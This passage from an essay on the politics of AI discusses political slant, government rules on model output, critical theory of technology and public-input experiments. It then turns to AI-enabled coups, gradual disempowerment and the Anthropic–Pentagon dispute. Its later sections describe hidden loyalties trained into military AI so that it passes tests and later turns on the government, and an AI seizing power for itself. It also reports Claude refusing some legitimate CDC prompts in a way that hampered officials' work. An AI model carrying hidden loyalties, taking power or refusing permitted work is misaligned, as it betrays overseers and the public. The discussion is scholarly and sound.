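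He admits that many studies of slant use poor methods, such as multiple-choice quizzes, and that some cannot be replicated. He thinks their number makes up for this, but it does so only if the studies have different flaws. A hundred studies that share a faulty questionnaire may all repeat its error. The parliamentary results help because they come from a different method.

"Inevitable" is therefore too strong. Honest answers will sometimes disappoint one side more than the other, and developers should not correct that imbalance. On other questions, the slant reflects somebody's choice of values, and a conservative may reasonably ask who made it. Some companies already market a different choice. Meta has said it wants its Llama models to explain both sides of contentious issues, and xAI presents its chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" models.

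### What governments demand of models

Governments already regulate the political content of AI output, although researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The companies must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages national unity.

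A technical document issued in February 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. A company must keep a set of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A developer therefore cannot stay out of politics by making its model refuse every political question. A national standard for the security of generative AI services followed in November 2025.

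These rules may explain DeepSeek's support for the Chinese government, but Chinese training text and Chinese raters could have had a similar effect.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, so the order's drafters evidently thought politics could enter a model's answers through the prompt. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

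The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of ideological dogma. Its definition of neutrality therefore starts by naming one side's ideas as the problem, although its rule about partisan judgments, read literally, would also forbid a conservative slant. The order also has a much narrower reach than China's rules, because it sets conditions on what the government buys, while China regulates what companies offer to the public. A company can still sell other customers a model that fails the order's conditions, but it may not want to maintain two versions.

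Government demands to change models are good evidence that people with power now want to control how models behave, even though officials can be wrong about what matters politically and governments have banned plenty of harmless books. A developer that calls its model a neutral tool has to explain why two rival states each want it changed in different directions.

### AI inside government

Discussions of slant concern flexible features, which a developer could have designed differently. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) think that Winner's other argument, about technologies that need certain social arrangements, deserves more attention when governments use AI. They argue that AI needs data, specialist knowledge and computing infrastructure. To provide these, government departments have to work across their usual boundaries and are drawn into partnerships with private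 companies. AI also brings certain working and environmental conditions.

Winner's distinction between a requirement and compatibility applies to a city that wants AI to sort applications for housing benefit. The city needs records from several departments, so some data sharing is close to a requirement. It does not strictly need a private supplier, because it could hire engineers and run a freely available model on its own computers. But that may cost more and take longer than buying a finished product, which a company can offer next month. Each city that buys the product has less reason to train its own staff, and after ten years it may have nobody left who could run the system without the company. Keymolen and van der Haak want governments to recognise this pull towards private suppliers early enough to resist it.

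This argument leaves open whether AI that people can reliably control favours central authority in general, which depends on who gets to give the orders as well as on what the technology requires.

### Agreement and disagreement with alignment researchers

Alignment researchers already accept much of what Winner says about design, including that technology is not neutral. Gabriel doubted that engineers could build a neutral learning method and add values later, and developers who write principles for their models know that they are making moral choices.

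An alignment researcher who finds a slant in a system will usually look for better raters, clearer rules or a different way of combining preferences. Langdon Winner would also ask who had the authority to choose the rules, and whether anyone should adopt the system at all. Alignment researchers seldom consider not building a system unless they fear a catastrophe.

Winner's idea of politics is also broader than the one behind tests of slant. The tests measure opinions, while Winner was interested in power, which a machine like the tomato harvester can shift without expressing an opinion. Suppose a city replaces its tenants' advice office with a chatbot that explains both sides of every housing dispute evenly. The chatbot would pass any test of political neutrality. But the office's staff also went to court with tenants and noticed when the same landlord kept appearing in disputes. Tenants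 would lose that help while landlords kept their lawyers, so the change would give landlords more power over tenants.

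## Efficiency as a social choice

Critical theorists of technology argue that every measure of efficiency involves a choice about what to count, and that people stop noticing the choice once engineers have built it into a machine. For example, a city that replaces its tenants' advice office with a chatbot can call the change efficient because the chatbot answers more questions for less money. If the city counted evictions prevented instead, the office might do better.

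### From Weber to Feenberg

Weber saw modern history as a process of rationalisation, in which calculation and control spread through social life. Firms keep accounts, offices follow written rules and factories time each task. He feared rationalisation would trap people in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, objects that Weber left people no rational way to resist, because on his account any protest against hierarchy looks like a protest against reason.

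In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, a leading member of the Frankfurt School, argued that people had once expected to determine through reason which ends were worth pursuing, but now used it mostly to choose the best means to ends they already had. This narrower use of reason is called instrumental reason. A person who reasons only in this way can find the cheapest method of making cigarettes but cannot judge whether anyone should make them.

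Herbert Marcuse, Horkheimer's colleague, accused Weber of confusing control over nature with control over workers. Every society needs to control nature, but managers also need to control workers because employees on a fixed wage gain nothing directly from producing more. A machine that sets the pace of work does part of the overseer's job. Feenberg gives the example of the assembly line, which raises output by imposing discipline. A cooperative whose members disciplined themselves might not consider the assembly line progress.

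Marcuse also wanted a new science and technology that would treat nature as a subject, though Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, finds it unclear what this would involve. Jürgen Habermas rejected the idea in a 1968 essay, describing technology as a project of the human species as a whole. People everywhere must work to survive, and their tools extend what their bodies already do, so no class or period can replace this project with another. For Habermas, the problem arises when governments treat political questions as technical ones. For example, citizens should discuss whether to flood a valley for a dam, even though engineers can calculate how high the dam must be.

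Feenberg thinks Habermas concedes too much to engineers by treating technology as neutral within its own sphere. Citizens can then argue only about where that sphere ends, while experts keep control of the design. The general need to control nature does not determine whether to build one large dam or five small ones, or whether to include a passage for fish. All of these dams would hold water, and people's interests help decide which gets built. Feenberg uses the term "formal bias" for a design that works properly but still favours some people, as right-handed tools do. Habermas is right that the strength of concrete is the same for everyone, but that is compatible with Feenberg's argument.

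### Bicycles, chat lines and child workers

Feenberg takes his account of the bicycle from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Early riders could choose a racing machine with a high front wheel, which was fast but unstable, or a "safety" bicycle with equal wheels, which was steadier but less exciting. The two designs shared the market for years. The high-wheeler was a good design for riders who wanted speed, though it now looks like a clumsy early version of the safety bicycle because the safety bicycle won. The case shows that engineering alone may not determine which design is best. But such a choice may not stay open forever. Air-filled tyres later made the safety bicycle faster as well, and racers took it up.

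The Minitel was a small terminal that France's telephone company gave subscribers for looking up information. The company made it resemble a telephone, fearing that people would not want office equipment at home. Users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to one another on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, often in search of companionship or sex. They changed what the system was for after its designers had finished, though they did not gain control of the telephone company.

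Child labour is the most political of the three cases. When Parliament debated limits on factory work in 1844, one member called regulation "a false principle of humanity" that was bound to defeat itself. Factory owners and economists said industry needed children and long hours. Parliament imposed limits anyway and industry adapted, which showed that relying on them was a habit that suited the owners rather than a technical requirement. Children went to school and later started work with more skill and discipline, which engineers then took for granted when they designed machines.

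Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for social interests that people have built into a technical standard, so that they look like plain technical sense. Explosions on American steamboats killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first proposed, and 1852, when it took effect. Shipowners argued that passengers showed they accepted the risk by continuing to buy tickets. After the government required safer designs, the accident rate fell dramatically. Once engineers had a code for boilers, nobody counted thick walls as an extra expense for safety. People considered a thin-walled boiler a bad boiler, and owners looked for the cheapest one that met the code. People therefore measure efficiency after the code has defined what counts as a proper boiler.

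Feenberg calls it democratic rationalisation when ordinary people force changes on a technical system so that it serves more of their interests and still works, often better than before. People with AIDS did this in medicine. Doctors had restricted access to experimental drugs to protect patients. The patients, many of whom already had networks from the gay rights movement, organised and won wider access.

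Feenberg picks cases that ended well, and he is too confident that a clever design can usually satisfy everyone. A kerb ramp helps wheelchair users and barely inconveniences other pedestrians, but no scheduling software can resolve a conflict like the one over the warehouse's cancelled shifts.

### Optimisation and instrumental reason

Reinforcement learning looks like a textbook case of instrumental reason. Engineers supply a reward, and the system finds an effective way to get it, whether or not the reward is worth having. But alignment researchers themselves warn about this, and the boat that circled its lagoon is a well-known example. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper about the robot and the paperclips, has since argued that engineers should give up fixed objectives and build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Critics who accuse the field of blindly optimising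 a fixed proxy are repeating a criticism its own members make.

Horkheimer would still object to Russell's robot, which would be a success if it learned exactly what its owner wanted and provided it, however foolish or cruel the owner's wishes were. His concern that people had stopped reasoning about ends is different from researchers' worry that a machine will pursue the wrong one.

Some developers deliberately keep their models instrumental. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the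 model should write it, and insisting on an ethical justification first would break the rules.

This is an excellent illustration of Horkheimer's argument. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to judge instructions by its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding morality for everyone who uses them. That is a good reason for a company to hold back, but it leaves the reasoning about tobacco to somebody else, and the model's obedience does not ensure that anyone will do it.

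### Helpfulness as a technical code

Developers can measure helpfulness by counting how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's. The resulting percentage usually reflects one person's opinion of each answer soon after reading it, although it looks as neutral as a physical measurement. The people whom the answers will affect do not rate them.

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an AI for next week's rota and gets two drafts. Draft A costs £10,000 in wages but changes 20 people's shifts at an hour's notice, while Draft B costs £10,400 and changes no one's. The manager will probably rate A as more helpful. But if each late change costs a worker £30 in childcare and travel, the full cost of A is £10,600, and B is more efficient. Both calculations are correct, but the first includes only the employer's costs and the second also includes the workers'.

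Engineers already know how to change the model to follow a different code. The developer could have warehouse staff rate the rotas as well as managers, or collect the ratings after a rota has been in use for a month. It could also rank a rule agreed with the staff, such as a week's notice of any change, above the manager's request in the chain of command. The model would then search for the cheapest rota that met the rule, as shipowners looked for the cheapest boiler that met the code. Managers might buy a competitor's product instead, which is one reason boiler codes had to apply to every ship.

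"Helpfulness" fits Feenberg's definition only in part, because a technical code works best when nobody sees it as a choice. OpenAI writes that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that more intelligence won't settle it. The company also lists keeping its own "license to operate" among the Model Spec's three goals, beside empowering users and developers and preventing serious harm. Critics don't need to expose a choice that OpenAI has already acknowledged. The choice is much harder to see in a league table that ranks models by how often raters preferred them.

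### Asking the public

If helpfulness is a social choice, the public could help make it. Two leading developers have tried this, and their experiments are a fair test of democratic rationalisation, judged by whether people outside the company changed the design and could make the change last.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which an AI judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the procedure. The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements on a platform called Polis, and each had to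 cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers cut the public's statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant. For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Whether a chatbot can make reports is a design decision, so the public could shape the model's conduct only within its existing design.

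To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If all 90 voters in one group support a statement and 2 of the 10 in the other group do, it has 92 per cent support overall, but its score, the product of the two groups' support rates, is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups would just have missed it. Huang and colleagues chose this rule to guard against the tyranny of the majority, but it also removes statements that divide the groups. A principle that chatbots should tell workers about their right to strike might well do so, and its removal would leave the company's existing practice in place.

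*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more stress on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but a single pair of models cannot show that public input generally makes models fairer.

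Anthropic kept the final say over its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write principles. A third of them were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

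The participants agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because random rankings would agree half the time if it counts pairs of answers, and because OpenAI concedes that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

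Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Nobody checked with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

The 27 October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows a model to write a persuasive political speech for a general audience, but not a message designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. A model may also write a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy" for gay people as unscientific. It still may not write erotica in most contexts, although OpenAI was exploring a "grown-up mode". These rules cover the subjects on which survey participants had disagreed with the Spec, but reviewers were also weighing changes already in progress, so the survey's influence is uncertain. OpenAI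 also says that its models' behaviour usually lags behind the Spec by up to three months.

### What happened to the disagreements

The same participants had also written and rated criteria for good answers, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) publishes in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria for each prompt, many of which conflict. The core version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

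In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list of criteria includes a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that does not scold. The core version omits both. It requires the model to warn of legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging job advertisements for men only. Nobody set out to remove the moral objection, but selecting for compatible criteria left the manager with reasons about lawsuits and profit. This is close to what Horkheimer meant by reason reduced to choosing means.

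The short and long lists were equally good at predicting which of two new answers a person would prefer. Both were right a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer who cared only about prediction would therefore have no reason to keep the minority's criteria.

### Decorative participation and unjust majorities

Critics of these projects say that companies consult the public and then do as they like. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and classed consultation without power as tokenism. OpenAI's survey would fall into that category. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process in which anyone at the company may propose a change and staff from many departments approve the final text.

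The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She also points out that a small internal team, helped by the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that developers have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* raises the technical objection that a public constitution informs only part of a model's reinforcement learning, so much of the model's behaviour comes from elsewhere.

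The AIDS patients chose their own demand and could keep up the pressure if doctors refused. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their participants and set the task, and the participants' involvement ended with it. Feenberg warned that legal forms of participation have little substance unless they grow out of people's own experience and resistance. By his standard, the companies ran competent consultations that fell short of democratic rationalisation.

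Giving the public the final say has its own dangers. Most users might want a chatbot that mocks an unpopular minority. People who judge one answer at a time may also miss effects that appear only at scale. For example, a participant could reasonably like a political message tailored to one voter without considering what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. OpenAI's reviewers did consider this, and a veto on those grounds is easy to defend. But democracies normally rely on courts and bills of rights to restrain majorities, rather than on a company that sells the product.

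*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes drawing more of a model's principles from law, because the public can at least vote for legislators, comment on proposed rules and serve on juries. Kevin Frazier, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. The newest proposal, *Living constitutions* (2026), has citizens continually revise the constitution of a "sovereign" model, one under their country's control. Citizens might find it easier to hold an elected government to that constitution than a company, though the government would also have its own interests to protect.

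Landemore's plan is the most ambitious. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Models would summarise the answers into a first draft, slower online discussions among people would correct it, and citizens' assemblies around the world could later amend or replace it. No court could enforce the result, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She admits that the models summarising the answers have biases. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

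She also admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. That happened largely because women organised for decades to demand it. A global consultation would need some way for the people it left out to organise for their inclusion.

### Agre's critique from inside engineering

Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, tried to change AI by building it differently. Agre (1997) recalls that as a student he could not find an original topic, because every idea he had led back to the same few techniques. The field's vocabulary was part of the reason. In its narrow technical sense, "planning" meant that a program works out a set of steps and then follows them. Researchers also used the word for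 any orderly behaviour, so someone who doubted that people live by making plans seemed to be denying that people think at all.

Agre began to write down small events in his day, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. They convinced him that people mostly get by through routine dealings with familiar surroundings. He read philosophy and sociology to find words for this, but at first he could not understand them because he read every sentence as the specification of a machine. Colleagues told him that if his ideas were any good, he should write a program that outperformed theirs. He came to think this demand was unfair because it required him to state his disagreement in the terms he disagreed with.

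Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, wrote programs, including Chapman's Pengi, which played a video game by responding to each situation as it arose, without a plan. Agre later noticed that Pengi still had a view of its whole world from above, which no person has, so an assumption he had meant to reject had survived in the design. He concluded that a clean break with a field's methods is impossible, but he did not consider the program a failure. He recommended what he called a critical technical practice, in which people keep building systems and, when they get stuck, ask whether the difficulty is a symptom of a mistaken idea that the whole field shares. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, places this work between engineering, philosophy and critical theory.

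Alignment researchers now use "preference" much as AI researchers used "planning" then. If a critic objects that a rater chose an answer out of duty, or because the instructions required it, a researcher can call that a preference too and fit the same reward model. The researchers who gave each answer a range of scores to show disagreement among raters were practising the kind of critique Agre wanted. He would probably add that the range is still derived from preferences, so part of the old assumption has survived, as it did in Pengi.

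Technical critics cannot choose who uses their work. Researchers cited the Pengi paper widely, and Agre thought this was partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. Military money had also given him the freedom to doubt. A foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years as a graduate student, and he spent many months of that time in the laboratory reading philosophy and literary theory. An alignment researcher whose employer wants to release a model next month may find it harder to get that much time to question the model's purpose.

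## Who gains power from obedient AI systems

The American military's interest in battlefield robots, which helped make Agre's program well known, raises a problem that better alignment research would not solve. A robot that is intent-aligned with its commander does exactly what the commander wants, even if that is to fire on a crowd, which many soldiers would hesitate to do. Success at intent alignment could therefore make conflicts between people worse, because whoever owned the machines would no longer have to win other people's cooperation.

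Rulers and employers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. According to Weber, this is partly why rulers encourage the belief that their rule is legitimate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to carry out the assault, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Obedient AI would make one-man rule easier to maintain by reducing the need for people who might refuse, though it does not require such rule in Winner's sense.

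### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into the systems the company sells, so that military robots pass the army's tests and later turn on the government. Or a few executives and officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons far better than anyone who might stop them.

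Automation need not go very far before it matters. Suppose a president needs 400 units to seize the capital and has 1,000 soldiers, of whom 30 per cent would obey the order. That gives only 300, so the plan fails. If the army replaces 200 soldiers with AI-controlled vehicles, without regard to who is loyal, the president can count on 200 vehicles and 240 soldiers, which is enough. If a is the automated share of the force and q is the share of soldiers who would obey, the share available for the coup is:

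a + (1 − a)q

If q is 0.3, this reaches 40 per cent when a is only about 0.14. The formula doesn't account for what the 560 soldiers who refuse do next. If they fight, the president may still lose. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

The argument assumes that AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, that armed forces will allow it to, and that it will obey. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that alignment would seem to be working if AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order. But the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The attempt would give a disobedient system an excellent opportunity to take power for itself, so people who mainly fear AI takeover also have a reason to prevent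 human coups.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid such uses, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several outside bodies. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Buying from several suppliers works well against a disloyal company. If four companies each supplied 250 of an army's 1,000 vehicles, a treacherous chief executive would control too few to take the capital. But a president who lawfully commands all 1,000 could still take it unless the vehicles refused.

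### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no conspiracy. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, companies and governments lose this reason to respond to what people want, and votes and consumer choices may be too weak to keep them responsive.

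Workers could lose leverage over a government if it came to depend less on taxing their wages. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the workforce costs it 35 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent, which it can probably withstand.

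People could lose power even if every AI obeys its owner. This scenario assumes that AI becomes better than people at most work, including management, and that competition keeps rewarding those who use it. A company that kept its clerks out of kindness would lose business to one that replaced them, so owners may feel they have little choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that people would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

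Chin and colleagues summarise the proposed remedies as estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening people's own influence. Measurement is the easiest of these. Limiting AI is harder because the companies and officials who would have to accept the limits often gain from it. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is relative, since one group can have it while another has lost it. A warehouse worker may lose influence decades before the warehouse's owner does, and an average for humanity would hide this difference.

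### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out people who fight back. Drawing on Dahrendorf and Mills, he argues that a theory of society as a set of interacting systems explains conflict poorly. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the feedback loops only make matters worse.

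Jedlička expects people who lose work or independence to AI to organise against it, and people whose living depends on the AI industry, from investors to employees, to organise in its defence. He recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI now threatens may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled, though he admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

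He is right that the scenarios need an account of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues give a short one, which he mentions. They assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. Whether that is plausible depends on how people resist. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them, but a strike by workers whose jobs AI can do would cost their employer little. A crowd facing soldiers can hope that some will change sides, but it can't expect that of obedient machines.

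AI could also make it harder for opponents to organise, by taking away the freedom to associate that Dahrendorf thought they needed. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million, and still could not follow everyone. A government with obedient AI might be able to follow everyone while relying on far fewer officials who could leak its plans or lose their nerve.

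The need for human cooperation was never a reliable check on power, however. British troops obeyed when the government sent them against the Luddites, and Soviet troops put down the East German rising of 1953. Even if human labour were no longer needed, people could still resist by voting, suing, boycotting and damaging equipment, and organisers can use AI themselves.

Who gains power may depend most on timing. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, and it could happen before such AI exists. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power have good reason to use it while they have it. This makes them less likely to lose power gradually and without resistance than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But owners can anticipate the same change, which gives them a reason to automate quickly.

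### Refusals that developers have written into their rules

Some developers have tried to make their models refuse orders as a soldier might. Anthropic reasons in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, and that AI could make those helpers unnecessary. It wants Claude to refuse as those helpers might have, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, remains accountable to others, and is acting openly. An absolute rule forbids Claude from helping anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

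Anthropic still keeps control of Claude. Under the constitution, Claude may decline a task but may not lie, sabotage work, or resist when the company retrains it or shuts it down. Claude should refuse to help an executive rig an election, but it might comply if the executive could have it retrained first. Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against such misuse, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The company has good reason to keep this control, because a model that resisted correction would be very dangerous if its values were wrong. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

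OpenAI relies more on ranking whose instructions its models follow. Under the Model Spec's chain of command, a ministry that buys a model ranks below OpenAI. The October 2025 version also commits OpenAI to some limits on how anyone may use its models. For example, the models should never help with persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI promises not to let people use them to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI can rewrite these commitments, as Anthropic can rewrite its constitution.

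### The dispute over Claude's military uses

In 2026 a dispute over such limits reached the courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see what the Department of Defense asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or switch it off once the department had it.

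In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a new contract term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

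Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better intent alignment would answer much of his objection to autonomous weapons, but it would only make AI more effective at surveillance.

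The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them six months to comply. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

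Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department relied on two different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. It also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

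On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

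### Who may set the limits

The government's supporters appeal to accountability. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Michael stated that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which could leave commanders waiting during an attack.

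The government also feared that Anthropic might have undisclosed guardrails based on the company's private view of morality, Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Such guardrails would be a milder version of the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Since nobody can fully verify what a model will do, the buyer has to trust the people who trained it. But that applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

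Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, but claimed that Anthropic could decide what to sell. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, went further in a brief supporting the company, arguing that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. Anthropic warned in its October petition that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

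The department has a strong case against a supplier that could interfere during an operation, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides can read before they sign, because it can buy elsewhere. It had also accepted these limits for some time, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. Forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, was a much harsher step.

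The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere also limits what one company's refusal can achieve. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break, and in a leaked memo Amodei called the agreement's protections "safety theater". Rivalry between developers makes it costly to refuse alone. The brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic is closer to the mobilisation Jedlička has in mind.

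Hegseth appealed to the American people and Amodei to democratic values, but the people whose records the department might search took no part in the negotiations. If the law on buying such records is out of date, Congress is the right body to change it. A private contract is a poor substitute because the two parties can rewrite it without telling anyone. Yet "all lawful uses" is weaker protection than it sounds, since the department's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and people cannot challenge surveillance they don't know about.

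### Who writes the grounds for refusal

A system that refuses its owner for the public's sake gives power to whoever decides when it should refuse. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025, when Anthropic's general rules led the commercial version of Claude to decline some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which got in the way of officials' work. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

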